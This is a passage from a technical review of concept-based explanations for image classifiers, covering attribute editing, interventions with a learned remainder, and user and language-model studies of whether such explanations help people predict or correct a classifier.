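At the last layer, no new images are necessary. Adding a vector $u$ to the features changes the score of class $k$ by exactly $w_k \cdot u$. The difficulty is choosing a $u$ that represents adding the attribute, which calls for its encoding direction and not the vector used to read it. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* estimates the encoding direction from the attribute score $z_j$:

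$$u_j = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[f(x),\, z_j(x)]}{\mathrm{var}[z_j(x)]}$$

In the earlier example with sofas and lighting, a sofa adds $(1, 0)$ to the features, but the best vector for reading it is $(1, -1)$. Let the class weights be $(1, 3)$. Adding a sofa then raises both the sofa score and the class score by 1. Moving the features along the reading vector by $(0.5, -0.5)$ also raises the sofa score by 1, but it changes the class score by $0.5 - 1.5 = -1$, so the estimated effect has the wrong sign.

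*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) edits a network's features to match a person's corrections to the attributes. The method replaces the original feature vector with the closest one that gives the corrected values when passed through a probe. With a linear probe and ordinary distance, this moves the features only along reading vectors, so it can have the same problem. The edits still improved an ordinary network's predictions on animal photographs. On chest X-rays, they did not help until the network was fine-tuned to respond to corrections. Before that, the network may have made little use of the listed attributes, or the edits may have moved its features in unhelpful directions.

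In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) erase several attributes at once. They map a network's features into CLIP's space, remove the directions for chosen words, map the result back and check the predicted class. They look for two kinds of minimal set: attributes that preserve the class when all others are erased, and attributes whose erasure changes it. In one example, keeping only "harbour" was enough to preserve the class "ship". This could mean that the network relies on the background, but CLIP's vector for "harbour" probably also contains some information about ships.

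For cars that a ResNet-18 classified correctly, one search found an average of about 1,600 minimal sets of attributes per image whose erasure changed the predicted class. With two other erasure methods, the same search found averages of 167 and 56. An attribute can therefore matter even if erasing it alone has no effect, because other attributes may carry the same information. Canizales and colleagues found that one erasure method often changed the predictions of VGG19 networks even when it erased nothing, so they dropped it for those networks. Image editors also need to be tested for whether they change predictions when they edit nothing.

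### Editing the weights

In 2022, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested whether people could repair a post-hoc bottleneck by deleting weights. They trained models on images with a misleading cue, such as tables that always appeared with a dog, and tested them on tables without dogs. In ten controlled scenarios, they set the cue's weight to zero and increased the class's remaining positive weights so that the total positive weight stayed the same.

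In a second experiment, 30 machine learning practitioners and researchers chose which attributes to delete in nine scenarios. They saw the ten attributes with the largest positive weights for the affected class, but not the model's accuracy. On average, they deleted 3.65 attributes in 34 seconds.

| Experiment | Model | Unedited | Edited | Fine-tuned on images without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
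| Known cue | attributes alone | 65.6% | 75.0% | 85.9% |
| Known cue | with remainder | 65.7% | 71.3% | 86.1% |
| Users' choices | attributes alone | 62.0% | 71.9% | 82.4% |
| Users' choices | with remainder | 64.2% | 73.6% | 85.6% |

By deleting attributes, users achieved nearly half of the accuracy gain from fine-tuning, and they needed no new images. Deleting the same number of attributes at random lowered accuracy by about two points, so the users' choices mattered. All 30 users improved the average accuracy, though only eight improved it in every scenario. The study measured accuracy only on the affected class, so it did not test whether the edits caused the classifier to mistake other images for that class.

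In the controlled scenarios, the model without a remainder gained nine points, but only three came from deleting the cue's weight. The rest came from enlarging the other weights. Adding a remainder reduced the gain, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute to information about the cue that stayed in the remainder. But in the user study, the gains with and without a remainder were almost equal. The two experiments used different networks and attribute lists, so it is hard to tell how much a remainder usually interferes with such edits.

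In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) have an expert remove unwanted attributes, then retrain the model to follow the expert's preferences. They retrain it because deleting a weight doesn't train the model to use something else instead.

### Correcting attributes beside a fixed remainder

A person can also correct the attributes of a single image, for example by telling a bird classifier that the belly is white, not yellow. Laguna and colleagues corrected more and more attributes in post-hoc bottlenecks with and without a linear remainder. On artificial data, animals and two collections of chest X-rays, the remainder slightly improved average performance but did not significantly affect how fast performance rose as more attributes were corrected. On the artificial data with missing attributes, corrections made the bottleneck worse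 with or without the remainder.

The slope is unchanged because, in the hybrid, changing attribute $j$ from $z_j$ to $z_j'$ changes the score of class $k$ by $W_{kj}(z_j' - z_j)$, whatever the remainder contains. But the remainder can keep this change from affecting the decision. Suppose that "yellow belly" adds 2 to a species' lead over its rival and "white belly" subtracts 2, while the remainder also encodes the colour, adding 3 for yellow and subtracting 3 for white. If the network mistakes a white belly for a yellow one, the lead is $2 + 3 = 5$. Correcting the attribute reduces it to $-2 + 3 = 1$, so the wrong species still wins. If the remainder changed too, the lead would be $-5$.

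Zabounidis and colleagues measured this effect in models trained with a remainder. They replaced an image's predicted attributes with the correct ones or with those of a random other image, and separately randomized the remainder. The table compares an ordinary remainder with one trained under the mutual-information penalty:

| Input to the class layer | CUB, ordinary | CUB, penalty | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, penalty |
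|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 79% | 76% | 60% | 60% |
| Correct attributes | 93% | 96% | 72% | 83% |
| Another image's attributes | 75% | 19% | 59% | 8% |
| Random remainder | 4% | 44% | 2% | 11% |

With an ordinary remainder, wrong attributes lowered accuracy on CUB by only four points, although CUB's attributes are sufficient to identify the species. The remainder evidently duplicated most of their information. Higher accuracy with correct attributes does not rule out such duplication. A model with whitening also reached 96% accuracy on CUB with correct attributes, but still had 60% with wrong ones.

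Unusual images make the problem worse. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) point out that each correction in a plain bottleneck replaces a predicted value with a standard one, so the inputs to the class layer become more normal with each correction. But a path that bypasses the attributes keeps supplying abnormal values from the image.

### Letting a correction reach the remainder

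The residual stochastic bottleneck (Marcou and colleagues, 2026) uses its joint normal distribution to update the remainder after each correction. The model then converts all values to 0 or 1 and passes them to a linear class layer. Training includes an intervention loss that penalizes wrong class predictions after all listed attributes have been corrected. This loss is adapted from *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026).

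Marcou and colleagues tested the model on full attribute lists and on lists cut to 22 attributes for birds and nine for animals. With the short lists, accuracy before any correction was:

| Model | Birds | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Joint distribution, no remainder | 49.0% | 68.4% |
| With remainder, no intervention loss | 64.4% | 91.9% |
| With remainder and intervention loss | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Ordinary network | 64.8% | 92.5% |

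Correcting all 22 bird attributes raised the full model's accuracy above 90%. A linear classifier given only the true values of these attributes reached 84.9%, so the remainder added useful information.

These models had 20 remainder features. With 500 remainder features and no intervention loss, corrections hardly changed the accuracy, even though the joint distribution could still pass them on. With the loss, the model with 500 features responded to corrections about as well as the one with 20. The loss therefore seems to matter more than the joint distribution when the remainder is large. A likely reason, which Marcou and colleagues mention as a limitation, is that the covariance describes uncertainty about one image, not variation across images. The network can predict "yellow belly" and a matching remainder value from the same pixels with almost no covariance between their uncertainties.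 Correcting the belly colour then leaves the remainder nearly unchanged.

The intervention loss covers the case where someone corrects every attribute, but few people would check 50 attributes per image. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting only some of them can make predictions worse. For example, if the remainder has learned to compensate for a frequent error in an attribute, correcting that attribute counts the same evidence twice. The paper proves that the harm can be arbitrarily large even when the remainder holds nearly all the missing class information and each attribute's own information stays in its score.

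They trained models with a remainder on 80 different sets of 50 bird attributes and corrected the attributes in 512 random orders. Without an intervention loss, correcting everything increased the average error measure by 0.0198. With the loss, it decreased by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the orders still passed through a point at which the model did worse than before any correction. The largest increase along the way averaged only 0.0054, so harm was common but usually small. Verghese and colleagues then added a penalty for every single correction that increases the error:

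$$\big[\ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S\big]_+$$

Here $\ell_S$ is the error after correcting the attributes in $S$, and the brackets replace negative values with zero. The penalty reduced the average largest increase to 0.0004 and the share of harmful orders to 51.4%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%.

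## Studies with people

A reader must decide which attributes are present in a new photograph before applying a weighted sum of attributes to it. Researchers get this information from human labels when they fit an explanation. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how well ordinary readers identify the attributes themselves, using 125 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Most had little background in machine learning.

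### Predicting the output from attributes

Participants in three of the four groups saw a photograph with a list of 8, 16 or 32 attributes and marked each one as present or absent. The web page turned their answers into scores for four scene classes, using weights from a sparse fit to the classifier's predictions. The participants then chose the class they thought the classifier had predicted. The fourth group made the same choice without attributes, using ten example images for each class.

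| Explanation | Participants | Present attributes recognized | Median time per image | Output predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 attributes | 25 | 71.7% ± 27.7 | 17.4 s | 64.8% ± 23.9 |
| 16 attributes | 25 | 61.0% ± 28.5 | 27.5 s | 63.2% ± 26.9 |
| 32 attributes | 50 | 56.8% ± 24.9 | 46.2 s | 63.6% ± 22.2 |
| Example images | 25 | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% ± 30.2 |

The ± values are standard deviations, and guessing would give 25%. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that attributes offer little to no advantage over examples, but the study was too small to establish this. If the deviations describe differences between participants, the 4.8-point lead of the 8-attribute group has a standard error of about 7.7 points, so the true difference could plausibly be between a 10-point disadvantage and a 20-point advantage. There is stronger evidence that recognition falls from 8 to 32 attributes,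 since the drop is 14.9 points with a standard error of 6.6. Recognition is measured as recall, so it doesn't count attributes that people wrongly marked as present.

The choice of images also limits the conclusions. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the explanation, given the correct labels, predicted the same class as the classifier. Someone who marked every attribute correctly would therefore have scored 100%, and all the errors in the attribute groups came from wrong marks. On ordinary photographs, the explanation's errors would add to these. A longer list's main advantage is that it agrees with the classifier on more images, and this selection removed that advantage. The similar accuracy at 8, 16 and 32 attributes therefore doesn't show that length is unimportant. All the photographs came from two scene groups, homes and commercial buildings, which were the two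 that ELUDE's attributes matched best.

For the attribute groups, the table gives the accuracy of the class that scored highest according to the participants' marks, not the accuracy of their final choices. The figures therefore measure how well people recognize attributes when a computer does the adding, and are only weak evidence of whether they understood the classifier. In the example group, accuracy depended on people's own judgement.

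Accuracy may have hardly changed when recognition fell because longer lists contain more redundant evidence. Suppose a reader chooses a class if they notice at least one of its attributes. With one such attribute and 71.7% recognition, the reader misses it 28% of the time, but with three attributes and 56.8% recognition, the reader misses all of them only 8% of the time, if the misses are independent.

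### How many attributes are too many

In a second task, participants chose which version of an explanation they preferred, with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 attributes, after seeing how many of the classifier's predictions each version matched. 12% chose 4 attributes, 28% chose 8, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32.

This limit is a rule of thumb based mostly on preferences. No group worked with more than 32 attributes, and nearly three-quarters of participants preferred 16 or fewer. Their choices also depended on how much the extra attributes improved accuracy for this classifier. One participant preferred 16 because the longer lists improved the match only slightly. Preferences might shift for a classifier that needs 64 attributes to reach a good match.

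ELUDE's explanations of the two smaller scene classifiers stay within the limit, with six attributes for indoor–outdoor and 29 for the 16 groups, but the explanation with 29 matched less than half of the classifier's decisions. Other methods start from much longer lists, with 112 attributes for birds, 660 for IBD and 1,197 for Network Dissection. A reader interested in one class needs only the attributes with a nonzero weight for that class, but there can still be too many. Ramaswamy and colleagues' example explanation for "bedroom" has 37. "Bed" has a weight of 4.2, while 23 others have weights between −0.5 and 0.5. Leaving out these 23 would make the list much easier to read, but the negative weights among them add up to −4.5, so the attributes with those weights could cancel the effect of the bed in a room that contains them all.

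A remainder also adds to the reader's work, because people can't look for an unnamed direction in feature space as they can look for a bed in a photograph. They must either get its value from the network or guess it from images with high and low values. ELUDE's remainder for the 16 groups adds eight such values. The participants in this study had no remainder, so their results probably understate the difficulty of using a full ELUDE explanation.

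Two recent studies offer ways to test whether people can give unnamed features a meaning. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) asked 72 users to find the odd one out among five images, choose another image that fitted a set, and name the property that a set shared. In one odd-one-out question, the odd image was both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat, so users could answer correctly without finding the intended property. *ConEx* (2026) asked 58 people to describe features in one or two words and measured how similar their descriptions were. Similar descriptions would show that people see the same thing in a feature, but they could all be wrong about what the network responds to. If these tests were applied to ELUDE, the results for single directions could also change with each training run.

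### Why "more reasonable" is not "more faithful"

In 2018, Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge IBD's explanations without making any predictions. Each rater saw two explanations of the same decision by the same network, labelled "Robot A" and "Robot B", and said on a five-point scale which robot was more reasonable. IBD's explanations were up to four heatmaps with attribute names. The alternatives were a single unnamed heatmap or several heatmaps of units named by Network Dissection. Each comparison had 200 evaluations from at least 40 raters. On average, raters found IBD more reasonable for every network tested.

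The abstract of the IBD paper says that these ratings show the explanations to be "more faithful and interpretable". The ratings are evidence only that they are more interpretable. Raters had no information about the network's calculations or its behaviour on other images, so they could judge only whether an explanation suited the picture. One rater preferred IBD because it explained "more items that are usually in a locker room", a reason based on what locker rooms contain rather than on how the network classified the image. Likewise, "webbed feet" will seem a reasonable explanation for a duck even if the classifier relies on the water.

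Zhou and colleagues' second experiment comes closer to testing the network, because it kept the method of explanation the same and compared a ResNet-50 with another network that had made the same decision. With IBD's explanations, raters judged the ResNet-50 more reasonable than AlexNet, VGG16 or ResNet-18, and about as reasonable as a mirrored copy of itself. The ratings therefore reflected some real difference between the networks. But IBD's attribute probes were most accurate on the ResNet-50, so the other networks may have looked less reasonable partly because the attribute names in their explanations were less accurate.

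Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, provide more direct evidence that plausible attributes can mislead. They showed images to 50 people, along with the weighted attributes that a concept bottleneck had used, and asked whether the model had classified each image correctly. People's average trust in a model correlated at 0.94 with its attribute precision, the share of the attributes it used that were actually present. The correlation with the model's accuracy was −0.47, which is not significantly different from zero. The reported p-values imply that they compared only eight models, so the exact correlations are uncertain. However, a more accurate model can clearly have lower attribute precision. In their experiments on birds, one model had 83.2% accuracy and 15.3% precision, while another had 77.5% accuracy and 53.8% precision.

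A particular concern with ELUDE is that people may trust its explanations whether or not the classifier uses the attributes they list. The attributes come from human labels, so nearly all those listed as present will be in the picture.

### Attributes as help with a decision

Recent studies have mostly tested whether attributes help people classify things correctly. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) analysed results from 705 participants who either sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent or told two species of sparrow apart. The model used six attributes per task, such as "striped chest", and correctly classified eight of the ten items each person saw.

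| Help from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted class | 81% | 79% |
| Predicted class and attributes | 83% | 82% |
| Predicted class and editable attributes | 83% | 83% |

Adding attributes did not significantly improve overall accuracy in either task compared with showing the predicted class alone. In the email task, attributes did help people notice errors. When the model was wrong, 68% of answers were right with fixed attributes, compared with 55% with the class alone. In the sparrow task, only people who changed at least one attribute were more accurate, at 86% compared with 79% for the predicted class alone, a difference that was just significant. These people may have been more attentive, although Bogani and colleagues point out that the same kind of user in the email study showed no comparable gain.

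The conditions favoured the attributes, because there were only six and Bogani and colleagues chose bird photographs in which all the relevant body parts were clearly visible. Participants also saw the model's answer, so the study doesn't test whether they could predict it.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, found a somewhat larger benefit in a smaller study. They had 104 people play blackjack with advice from a model. With an accurate model, players made the correct move 84.6% of the time when shown only the advice and 91.0% when also shown the attributes. With a less accurate model, the figures were 78.1% and 81.4%. The abstract reports no significant gain in accuracy, but the results section gives a p-value of 0.042 for the benefit of showing attributes. This is weak evidence, because the test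 was one-sided and each group had only about 13 people. Letting players edit the attributes brought no significant further gain.

In the same paper, 12 people with expertise in dermatology diagnosed skin conditions using a model that was right on 70% of the images. They agreed with the model on 81.8% of the images where they edited no attributes, and with its initial answer on 65.6% of the images where they edited some. Furby and colleagues suggest that editing helped the experts trust the model appropriately. But the experts may have edited attributes when they already doubted the answer, which would produce the same pattern.

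### Language models as readers

Simulation tests measure whether an explanation helps people predict a classifier's output. In *VisionLogic* (2025), for example, participants study images with explanations and the classifier's predictions, then predict its output for new images without explanations. A control group never sees the explanations. This tests what people have learned about the classifier more directly than Ramaswamy and colleagues' task, in which the page calculated the scores.

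Because such studies need many participants, *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used language models instead of people to read the explanations. It tested text classifiers instead of image classifiers, with tasks such as identifying a person's profession from a biography. The explanations used directions found in the classifier's second-to-last layer, which the researchers described mainly by the words that activated them most. Explanations made no detectable difference to the main language model's predictions when the classes had their real names, but they clearly helped when the researchers replaced names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0". The researchers suggest that with real names, the language model solved the task itself and ignored the explanations. They also caution that there is no proof that people would rank the methods in the same order.

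Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, repeated the experiment with newer language models and found problems with both versions. With real class names, explanations usually improved predictions only slightly. Language models that saw neither explanations nor examples still scored above 70% on several datasets. Half of the test texts were ones that the classifier had got wrong, so a reader who always gave the true class would score 50%. If the reader also predicts a share $e$ of the classifier's errors, the score is at most

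$$0.5 + 0.5\,e$$

A score of 70% therefore requires $e$ to be at least 40%. The language models often made the same mistakes as the classifier without having learned anything about it.

Hiding the class names created a different shortcut. The researchers added a deliberately uninformative explanation that used the classes as attributes, linking "Class_0" to "surgeon". The explanation revealed what the hidden label meant but nothing about how the classifier worked, yet it outscored all the real methods. ConSim's clear gains with hidden names may therefore partly reflect explanations that revealed the class names. These tests used fairly small language models without step-by-step reasoning, so stronger models might make better use of explanations.

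The small gains with real class names roughly match the results of the studies with people, in which attributes usually added only a few points over a simpler form of help. The match is only rough because those studies used different tasks and mostly measured how often people decided correctly.

Photographs allow the same shortcuts. A reader can recognize a bedroom without using the explanation, and an attribute such as "canine" reveals the class "dog". Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the classifier's errors in the test and adding a baseline that reveals only the class names. For a scene classifier, the test could include garages that the network labels "bedroom". Readers who relied on recognizing the garage would answer wrongly, so they would need to know something about the network to predict its output.
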